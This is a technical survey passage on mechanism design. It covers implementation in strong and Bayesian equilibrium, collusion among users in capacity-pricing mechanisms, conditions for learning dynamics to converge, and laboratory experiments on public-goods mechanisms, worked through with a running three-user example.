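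Maskin also gives a positive result for goals that never leave anyone worse off than some status quo. Every player names an outcome. If they all name the same one, the planner chooses it, and otherwise the status quo remains. The strong equilibria give exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes that nobody likes less than the status quo. When players may have any ranking, choosing these outcomes is the only goal with this guarantee that a planner can implement in strong equilibrium.

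To share a capacity of 12, the three users could each name an allocation and a list of payments that add up to zero. If they disagree, nobody receives or pays anything. Every strong equilibrium has a total value of 76, because at any lower total, all three could switch to a better allocation with payments that make everyone gain. But three different proposals form a Nash equilibrium with a total value of zero. The rule therefore relies on the users to find every agreement that would benefit them all.

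*Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (2026) studies a related setting where agents agree on payments to each other before voting. Under consensus rules, which let agents veto outcomes, there is always a strong equilibrium that leaves nobody worse off.

Dutta and Sen gave the first complete characterisation of the goals a planner can implement in strong equilibrium. They work directly with mechanisms, while some others use effectivity functions, which list the outcomes each group can force. Hayashi, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral strong implementation*, observe that the existing characterisations are not intuitive and can be hard to check.

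### Nash, strong and double implementation

A mechanism that implements a goal in strong equilibrium may also have bad Nash equilibria, as in the example of the three conflicting proposals. A mechanism whose Nash equilibria are all optimal may have no strong equilibrium, because at each of those equilibria some group can gain by changing strategies together.

Nash and strong implementation also differ in which goals they can achieve. Maskin's rule "b if both prefer it, otherwise a" is implementable in strong equilibrium, but it is Pareto optimal and not dictatorial, so by the two-player impossibility theorem no mechanism implements it in Nash equilibrium. The reverse holds for the rule that selects all weakly Pareto optimal outcomes. Maskin and Sjostrom note that this rule satisfies monotonicity and no veto power, so it is implementable in Nash equilibrium with three or more players. By Maskin's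 impossibility result, it is not implementable in strong equilibrium if there are at least three outcomes and players may rank them in any way.

Double implementation requires a single mechanism whose Nash equilibrium outcomes and strong equilibrium outcomes are each exactly the optimal ones. It suits a planner who does not know which groups can cooperate, as in Suh's *Double implementation in Nash and strong Nash equilibria* (1997). Suh found a necessary and sufficient condition, but it is hard to apply directly. *An algorithm for verifying double implementability in Nash and strong Nash equilibria* (2002) provides a procedure for checking it.

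The prospects for double implementation are better in economies, where players cannot have arbitrary preferences over outcomes. Maskin and Sjostrom report that any monotonic and Pareto optimal goal can be doubly implemented in an exchange economy if it always gives everyone something, even if members of a group can trade with each other afterwards. In *Double implementation by a simple game form in the commons problem*, Shin and Suh (1997) look for simpler mechanisms in which players sharing a commons announce only quantities.

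### A price agreement among the three users

Sinha and Anastasopoulos's mechanism does not prevent joint deviations. With a capacity of 12 and no refunds, the three users demand 6, 4 and 2 units at a price of 4 and pay 48 in total. If they all quote a price of 0 and keep their demands, they receive the same amounts and pay nothing, so the optimal Nash equilibrium is not a strong equilibrium.

Pairs can gain too, even though the third user still quotes 4 and anyone whose quote differs from the others' average pays a penalty. The table shows how each user's utility changes when demands stay the same:

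| New quotes | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three quote 0 | +24 | +16 | +8 |
| Users 1 and 2 quote 0 | +8 | +4 | −8 |
| Users 1 and 3 quote 2 | +5 | +4 | +1 |
| Users 2 and 3 quote 2 | +8 | +3 | +1 |

Every pair has a profitable deviation, so the equilibrium is not even 2-strong. These agreements don't reduce total value if everyone keeps to their demands, because they only change who has the money. But the users have reason to break them. If all three quote 0, user 1 wants 10 units and can get them by raising its demand from 6 to 30. This shrinks the others' shares and reduces total value from 76 to about 63.6.

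This matters because some definitions count a joint deviation only if its members would keep to it. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) uses semi-strong equilibrium, which counts a joint deviation only if all members gain and their new messages form a Nash equilibrium among themselves while everyone else's messages stay the same. The optimum passes this test. The three users cannot all gain this way because every Nash equilibrium has the same allocation and taxes. No pair can either, because with the third user's message fixed, the pair's only equilibrium gives the original allocation at a price of 4. The danger therefore comes mainly from users who can enforce their agreements, for example through a contract.

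Returning the revenue removes the users' common interest in a low price. Suppose each user receives the simpler refund described earlier, an equal share of the capacity times the others' average quote. The users' net payments are then 8, 0 and −8. If they all quote 0, user 1 gains 8, user 2 gains nothing and user 3 loses 8. No other common quote can benefit all three, because when the link is full, their net payments add up to zero and their total utility cannot exceed 76.

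Smaller groups can still gain. If users 1 and 2 quote 3 while user 3 quotes 4, user 1 gains 0.75, user 2 loses 0.25 and user 3 loses 3, so user 1 can compensate user 2 and still gain. Users 1 and 3 can instead take money from the planner by moving their quotes apart. If user 1 quotes 4 + 2/9 and user 3 quotes 4 − 2/9, user 1 pays a lower price, user 3 receives a larger net payment, and each gains 1/9 after penalties.

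Sinha and Anastasopoulos's own refund has a more serious weakness, because users can inflate it by raising all their demands in the same proportion. The inflated demands are also a Nash equilibrium, so users need no contract to sustain them, and the optimum fails even the semi-strong test.

If a mechanism's budget balances for all messages, the planner never runs a deficit, but a group of players can still shift costs onto the others. In Walker's mechanism, the three neighbours announce 0, 2 and 0 and build a park of size 2 at prices of 4, 2 and 0 per unit. If the first two announce 1 and 1 instead, the park stays the same size but the prices become 3, 1 and 2. Each of them saves 2, and the third neighbour pays 4. They can shift more of the cost by moving their numbers further in the same directions, since the mechanism has no penalties. Their agreement needs enforcement, because at the lower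 price the first neighbour would want a bigger park.

### Partly honest players

Since the complete characterisations are hard to use, some authors look for simple sufficient conditions. Korpela (2013), in *A simple sufficient condition for strong implementation*, noted that strong equilibrium had no counterpart to Maskin's pair of conditions and proposed one. Part of this condition is an "axiom of sufficient reason". Suppose a is optimal for v, and each player ranks every outcome that is no higher than a under v no higher than b under w. Then b must be optimal for w. Monotonicity is the special case in which a and b are the same outcome.

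Savva (2018), in *Strong implementation with partially honest individuals*, replaces this axiom with an assumption about behaviour. A partially honest player tells the truth unless a lie leads to an outcome they strictly prefer. Savva cites experiments in which subjects either always told the truth or lied mainly when they gained by it. If there are at least three players, all are partially honest and the planner knows this, three conditions are sufficient for implementation in strong equilibrium:

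- Some outcome is worse for every player than any optimal outcome, whatever the preferences.
- No optimal outcome is worse for everyone than some other outcome.
- If a is optimal, everyone likes b at least as much as a, and someone is indifferent between them, then b is also optimal.

None of these compares one list of preferences with another, so the goal need not be monotonic. A partially honest player takes the role that a test agent has in Maskin's theorem. When everyone agrees on a false list, any player can report the true list, raise a flag and name the same outcome. The outcome does not change, so a partially honest player prefers to do this, and the false consensus is not an equilibrium. Savva uses the result to implement the Nash bargaining solution, which divides a resource to maximise the product of the players' utilities. The mechanism still includes an integer game.

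Partial honesty offers little protection in the price-quoting mechanism. A quote of 4 is not a report about anyone's preferences, so a user who quotes 0 is not lying. Even if users regarded it as a lie, partial honesty would not deter them, because it matters only when a lie brings no gain, and they would gain money from this one.

Stronger concern for others does not necessarily help the planner either. Savva and colleagues study Berge equilibrium, in which each player's opponents jointly do what is best for that player. If players may rank outcomes in any strict order, every weakly Pareto optimal rule that a planner can implement in this equilibrium is dictatorial, with any number of players.

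Bouchta, Doghmi and Ziad (2025), in *Strong Nash Implementation and Economic Applications*, restrict preferences rather than assume anything about honesty. They require at least two players to have "separately exclusive alternatives", meaning that each of the two prefers their own alternative to the other's, and everyone else prefers any socially chosen outcome to either player's alternative. With three or more players, a strengthened form of monotonicity and unanimity are then sufficient. Unanimity means that an outcome everyone ranks first must be optimal.

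Allocating scarce capacity can fit this description. If payments are zero and the planner always gives every user something they value, then "user 1 gets 10 units and the others get nothing" and "user 2 gets 8 units and the others get nothing" would serve as the two alternatives. As with several earlier results, the condition may fail when the optimum leaves someone with nothing.

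## Finding out whether players reach the equilibrium

A proof that every equilibrium is optimal helps the planner only if the players reach an equilibrium. Economists usually give two reasons to expect this. Players may know each other's valuations and work out the equilibrium in advance, or they may play the game many times and adjust their messages until nobody wants to change.

### Working out the equilibrium or learning it

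A few firms that have dealt with each other for years may know each other's valuations well. Even then, they all have to expect the same equilibrium. In Sinha and Anastasopoulos's demand-and-price mechanism, the three users reach the optimum by demanding either 6, 4 and 2 units or 12, 8 and 4. If user 1 expects the larger demands and the others expect the smaller ones, they demand 12, 4 and 2. The planner scales these down to about 8, 2.7 and 1.3 units, and total value is about 72.9 instead of the optimal 76.

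Hurwicz did not want to assume that players know so much. As Maskin and Sjostrom recount, he imagined that each player would keep revising their message by a fixed rule until nobody wanted to change. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2018), in *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees*, note that Nash also interpreted equilibrium this way in his thesis. They argue that a mechanism is more robust when more learning rules lead its players to the equilibrium.

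Early results on whether players reach equilibrium by adjusting their play were discouraging. Maskin and Sjostrom cite Jordan's 1986 proof that when a mechanism implements competitive market outcomes in Nash equilibrium, its equilibria are generally unstable if players adjust continuously.

### When valuations stay private

If players meet only once and know only their own valuations, the appropriate concept is Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each player has a type, which determines their valuation, and all players hold the same beliefs about how likely each combination of types is. In equilibrium, each player, whatever their type, sends a message that maximizes their expected utility, given how the other players' messages depend on their types.

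Let f be the rule that gives the planner's desired allocation and payments for each list of types. Maskin and Sjostrom show that the planner can implement f in Bayesian Nash equilibrium only if, for every player i, every true type θᵢ and every other type θᵢ′,

E[uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ].

This is the incentive constraint, which follows from the revelation principle. Honesty must be the best policy on average when everyone else is honest.

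Suppose the capacity is 12 and everyone knows the valuations of users 1 and 2, but only user 3 knows whether its own valuation is low, 6x − x²/2, or high, 12x − x². The optimum allocates 2 units to user 3 in the low case and 3.6 in the high case. The other users can't contradict a false claim by user 3, as they could with complete information. Claiming the high valuation when the true one is low would gain user 3 5.12 in value, and claiming the low valuation when the true one is high would lose it 10.24. So for user 3 to report truthfully in both cases, the planner must charge between 5.12 and 10.24 more for the larger allocation.

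The incentive constraint makes honesty an equilibrium but does not rule out other equilibria. Strong implementation also requires a Bayesian version of monotonicity. Suppose the players follow a plan in which some types pretend to be others, and this leads to the wrong outcome. The planner must then be able to offer some player an alternative that they would want under this plan but that no type of that player would want if everyone were honest. Under complete information, the flag that breaks a false consensus serves the same purpose.

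Jackson proved in 1991 that in economic settings with three or more players, these two conditions are sufficient if the planner wants exactly one outcome for each list of types. Maskin and Sjostrom add that Bayesian monotonicity is a very weak requirement when utility is quasi-linear and the planner can use lotteries. They also note that most of this literature assumes the planner knows the players' beliefs.

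Some mechanisms in earlier sections cannot work in a single round when valuations are private. Garjani and colleagues' planner grants every request. In the example, user 1 should receive 6 units if user 3 has the low valuation and 5.2 if user 3 has the high one. User 1 does not know user 3's valuation, so no single request is right in both cases. Such a mechanism has to rely on repeated play.

### Conditions for adjustment to converge

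Even a unique equilibrium may be hard to reach. In the earlier example, firms produce at no cost and sell at a price of 12 minus total output. Suppose that in each round, every firm makes its best reply to the others' outputs in the previous round. To do so, it subtracts their total from 12 and produces half the result.

Two firms that start at zero each produce 6, then 3, 4.5 and 3.75, approaching the equilibrium of 4. Their best replies form a contraction, meaning one round of replies shrinks the distance between any two lists of messages by at least a fixed proportion. A game with this property has exactly one equilibrium, and repeated best replies lead to it from any starting point.

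If three firms start at zero and each plays its best reply, they all produce 6, then 0, then 6 again, and never reach the equilibrium of 3. Their best replies are only non-expansive, meaning that they never move two lists of messages further apart but may not bring them closer. The firms can reach the equilibrium by moving only part of the way from their last output to their best reply. If each moves halfway, all three reach 3 in one round. This averaging is called a Krasnoselskij iteration, and it converges for any non-expansive map from a closed, bounded and convex set of messages to itself.

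With four firms, an error of 1 in every output becomes an error of 1.5 in the opposite direction, so best replies are no longer non-expansive. Firms that move halfway to their best replies still converge to the equilibrium, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Another helpful property is supermodularity, which here means that each player's best reply never falls when another player's message rises. Milgrom and Roberts proved that a wide class of learning rules then leads players into the range between the lowest and highest equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, players therefore converge to it. But when two players choose efforts x and y between 0 and 1 and each receives 3xy − x − y, the lowest equilibrium is (0, 0) and the highest is (1, 1), so the result doesn't rule out any pair of efforts.

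Neither contraction nor supermodularity implies the other. The two firms' best replies are a contraction, but each firm's best reply falls when the other's output rises. When two players both receive −(x − y)², each player's best reply rises with the other's action, but every pair with x = y is an equilibrium, and a contraction would allow only one.

### A mechanism designed to converge

Sinha and Anastasopoulos build contraction into the rules of a mechanism for users who can communicate only with their neighbours in a network. For each resource, every user sends its own demand and a copy of every user's demand, including its own. Penalties discourage inaccurate copies. Each copy is supposed to equal ξ times the number it reproduces, where ξ is just below 1, so errors shrink as they pass from neighbour to neighbour.

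They prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium, which is optimal and balances the budget. They also prove that best replies form a contraction if the designer chooses ξ and a price parameter suitably. A theorem by Healy and Mathevet then implies that users reach the equilibrium under many learning rules. Users can reply to the last round, to an average of several recent rounds or, as in "fictitious play", to the whole history.

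To choose the parameters, the designer must know bounds on how fast marginal values fall. For a single resource, the rate must lie between 1/η and η for some known η. Garjani and colleagues' payment formula has a similar requirement, since its scale α must be small enough for an equilibrium to exist.

In a simulation with 31 users and η set to 25, the distance to equilibrium fell exponentially. It fell faster in a well-connected random network than in a tree, and faster when users gave more weight to recent rounds. The values of ξ were all within about 0.001 of 1. The simulated users always made the prescribed replies, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but does not test how people would behave.

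The guarantee also requires long messages. With 31 users, each must send 32 numbers per resource, most of them about other users' demands.

### Adjustment under Garjani and colleagues' payment formula

Plain best replies can fail badly under Garjani and colleagues' formula. Suppose the capacity is 12, α is 1, and the three users start by requesting all they want and quoting a price of zero. If everyone then makes their best reply to the previous round, their messages are:

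| Round | Requests | Total | Quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 8, 6 | 24 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 14, 12, 10 | 36 | 8, 8, 8 |
| 3 | 6, 4, 2 | 12 | 16, 16, 16 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 13, 14, 15 |

In round 3 the requests are optimal, but the quotes are four times too high, so everyone drops out in round 4. Starting closer to the equilibrium does not help, because an error that all users share grows by a factor of about 1.4 per round on average.

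Garjani and colleagues therefore slow the adjustment in two ways. In each round, the planner announces the totals of all requests and quotes. Each user then looks for the message that maximises its utility minus μ/2 times the squared distance from its previous message, and moves only a fraction τ of the way towards it. Since satisfaction is partly random in their model, users estimate it from samples that grow larger each round.

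Their convergence theorem has several assumptions:

- Each user's possible requests form a closed, bounded and convex set.
- Valuations are strongly concave, and marginal values do not change abruptly.
- The random part of marginal satisfaction has limited variance.
- Quotes have an upper limit.
- The slowed replies, before averaging, are non-expansive.

Under these assumptions, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium goes to zero. But the last assumption is hard to check, and Garjani and colleagues do not derive it for general valuations. They state that it can be shown for quadratic valuations, and that in a simple case with n users, μ ≥ nα/(n − 1) is enough.

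The three users belong to that simple case, with a threshold of 1.5, but the assumption doesn't hold for them. Suppose everyone requests the optimal amount but quotes 5 instead of 4, so each user's message is at a distance of 1 from equilibrium. With μ at 1.5, each user next replies with a request about 0.42 too low and a quote about 0.92 too high, which increases the distance to about 1.007. A larger μ makes this increase smaller but never removes it.

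The algorithm can still converge here. With μ at 1.5 and τ at 0.2, small errors eventually shrink by about 3% per round. But proving this convergence requires a different argument, perhaps with another measure of distance. The theorem also relies on a unique equilibrium. If the planner's multiplier is not unique, several common prices are possible, and the users' starting messages may determine which one they reach and therefore how much each pays.

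Garjani and colleagues tested the algorithm on a model of the Sioux Falls road network with 24 nodes, 76 road segments and six charging stations. Fifty simulated drivers, each needing 20 to 70 kilowatt-hours, chose where to charge and how to get there. Travel times and electricity prices varied randomly by up to 20%.

With τ at 0.2 and μ at 1, the distance to the planner's optimum fell to a ten-millionth of its starting value within 400 rounds. Payments eventually summed to zero, and no driver ended up worse off than if they had stayed out. The mechanism's charges rose at stations 2 and 6, which had the least capacity and the cheapest electricity. Convergence was slower with τ at 0.5 and 0.8.

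This is good evidence that the algorithm can find the optimum in a network of realistic shape, even though the proof has a gap. But the drivers had quadratic valuations and followed the algorithm exactly. Real drivers would need software to exchange hundreds of messages before each trip. They would also need a model of their own satisfaction, because they could not gather enough observations by driving. A sample that grows by just 4% per round becomes more than six million times larger over 400 rounds.

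### Keeping allocations feasible during adjustment

In round 2 of the table, the three users request 36 units on a link that can carry 12, so the planner cannot grant the requests as it is supposed to. If the planner could exceed the limit, for example by buying extra electricity at a high price, such a round would only cost money, but a communication link has no such reserve.

Sinha and Anastasopoulos argue, in discussing their mechanism for groups that share a connection, that repeated play can justify Nash equilibrium on a network only if the allocation stays feasible in every round, because traffic cannot exceed a link's capacity even briefly. The mechanism ensures this by scaling down the demands. Their later mechanism guarantees convergence but not feasibility in every round, because its allocations are certain to add up to the available amount only once the copies of everyone's demands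 are accurate.

Feasibility does not guarantee convergence either. Sinha and Anastasopoulos call the scaling mechanism "learning ready" and leave it to future work to design a version that is sure to converge. In the version for a single link, the three users' demands can grow each round. Suppose they start by demanding 10, 8 and 6 units and quoting zero. The planner scales these demands down to 5, 4 and 3 units. User 1 wants 10 of the 12 units, so it next demands five times the others' combined demand. The three demands rise to 70, 32 and 18 units, and then to 250, 176 and 102.

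The quotes stay at zero. When the link is full, a user who quotes more than the others only pays a penalty, so best replies never raise a common price. The third-round allocation, about (5.7, 4, 2.3), happens to be close to the optimum, but the demands never settle. If the system caps demands, all three users end up at the cap with 4 units each, which is the bad equilibrium described earlier.

Quotes have to rise when demand exceeds capacity, as they do under Garjani and colleagues' formula. The modified penalty for capped demands also makes them rise, and it can be combined with scaling. A designer who wants both feasible allocations and responsive prices could start with that combination, but would still have to prove that the adjustment converges.

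### Laboratory experiments

Experiments can show whether people find an equilibrium when nobody tells them how to adjust. Much of the evidence comes from public goods experiments. In *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, Chen and Plott (1996) had 20 Caltech students play in four groups of five. Each student proposed an addition to a public good, and the mechanism penalised proposals that differed from the average of the other members' proposals. Every group played 25 paid rounds with the penalty parameter γ set to 100, and 25 or 26 with it set to 1. Two groups started with the low penalty and two with the high one.

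| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the highest possible total payoff | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Rounds with the optimal amount of the good | 28% | 47% |
| Proposals equal to the equilibrium proposal | 38% | 80% |
| Best replies to the previous round | 40% | 80% |
| Best replies to the average of all earlier rounds | 52% | 81% |

In theory, all the equilibria in this experiment are optimal under either penalty, so the planner can't use the equilibrium proof to choose between the penalties. The planner can instead compare how students' best replies change under each one. The fourth student's best reply falls by about 3.1 with the low penalty if the other four students each raise their proposals by 1, but rises by 0.8 with the high penalty. Repeated best replies therefore converge with the high penalty, but overshoot and diverge with the low one.

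The high penalty also made the equilibrium easier to guess. With γ at 100, all five students had an equilibrium proposal of 1, while with γ at 1 their equilibrium proposals ranged from −1 to 3. The experiment cannot separate the effect of stability from the effect of having an equilibrium that is easier to guess.

*Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* (Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker, 2012) compares Walker's mechanism with later ones by Kim and Chen. In equilibrium, all three provide the optimal amount of a public good and charge each participant a personal price. Under Kim's and Chen's mechanisms, participants also predict the amount and pay a penalty if they are wrong. Chen's also charges them for other people's errors. Chen's mechanism was supermodular with the parameters used in the experiment.

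The main experiment had 81 students at the University of Arizona, in nine groups of three for each mechanism. Each group played 40 rounds. The students knew their own valuations but not the others', and could use a calculator to see how different messages would affect their profit. The highest possible surplus was 243 per round.

| | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of requests from equilibrium, last 10 rounds | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
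| Share of possible surplus, last 20 rounds | 26% | 77% | 78% |
| Cases where someone was worse off than without the good, last 20 rounds | about 29% | about 5% | about 40% |
| Average budget imbalance, last 20 rounds | 0 | 48 | 971 |

Walker's mechanism performed worst at choosing the amount, although its equilibrium is optimal and its budget always balances. It did poorly because each round of best replies moves players further from the equilibrium. If all three requests are 1 too high, the best replies are 2 too low, and the best replies to those are 4 too high. Van Essen and colleagues note that Chen and Tang in 1998 and Healy in 2006 also found that Walker's mechanism did not converge.

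Chen's supermodular mechanism brought requests closest to equilibrium, but its penalties were so large that the average budget imbalance was four times the highest possible surplus. Van Essen and colleagues ran further sessions with the smallest penalties that keep the game supermodular. Requests were further from equilibrium, and the imbalance still exceeded 243 in 68% of cases. Van Essen and colleagues prefer Kim's mechanism, which is not supermodular but produced almost the same surplus at a much lower cost. Under both Kim's and Chen's mechanisms, requests stopped getting closer to equilibrium towards the end, so it is unclear whether more rounds would have helped.

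These results are a reason for caution about any mechanism whose proof covers only equilibrium. Efficiency, voluntary participation and, in many mechanisms, budget balance are guaranteed only at the equilibrium, so all three can fail while players search for it. The experiments provide less evidence about how a capacity mechanism would perform, because they had only one good, small groups and no limit that demands could exceed. To find that out, a designer would have to test the mechanism itself, with the penalties and caps that the real system would use.

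### Players who look ahead

Convergence theorems assume that players react to past messages without considering how their own messages will affect later rounds. Maskin and Sjostrom object that a fully rational player would exploit others who behave this way.

Under Garjani and colleagues' formula, user 1 can do so by repeating the same request and quote in every round. At the equilibrium with a capacity of 12 and α at 1, user 1 receives 6 units, pays 14 and has a utility of 28. Suppose it instead always requests 4 units and quotes 3. If users 2 and 3 keep making their best replies, they settle at 5 and 3 units and also quote 3. User 1 pays nothing because it receives exactly a third of the capacity. Its utility rises to 32, while total value falls from 76 to 73.

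This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, because user 1 could gain in any single round by requesting more. User 1 holds back because a larger request would raise the others' quotes in later rounds. The formula prevents users from lowering their own price within a round, but repeated play lets them do it over time.

User 1 could discover this strategy by trial and error, without knowing the others' valuations, but that may be difficult in practice. Maskin and Sjostrom cite experiments that Smith reported in 1979, in which groups seemed more likely to reach a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game when players did not know each other's payoffs. They suggest that players may find it too hard to manipulate an opponent whose payoffs they don't know. If so, private valuations may make repeated play more likely to reach the equilibrium, even though they make it harder to calculate.
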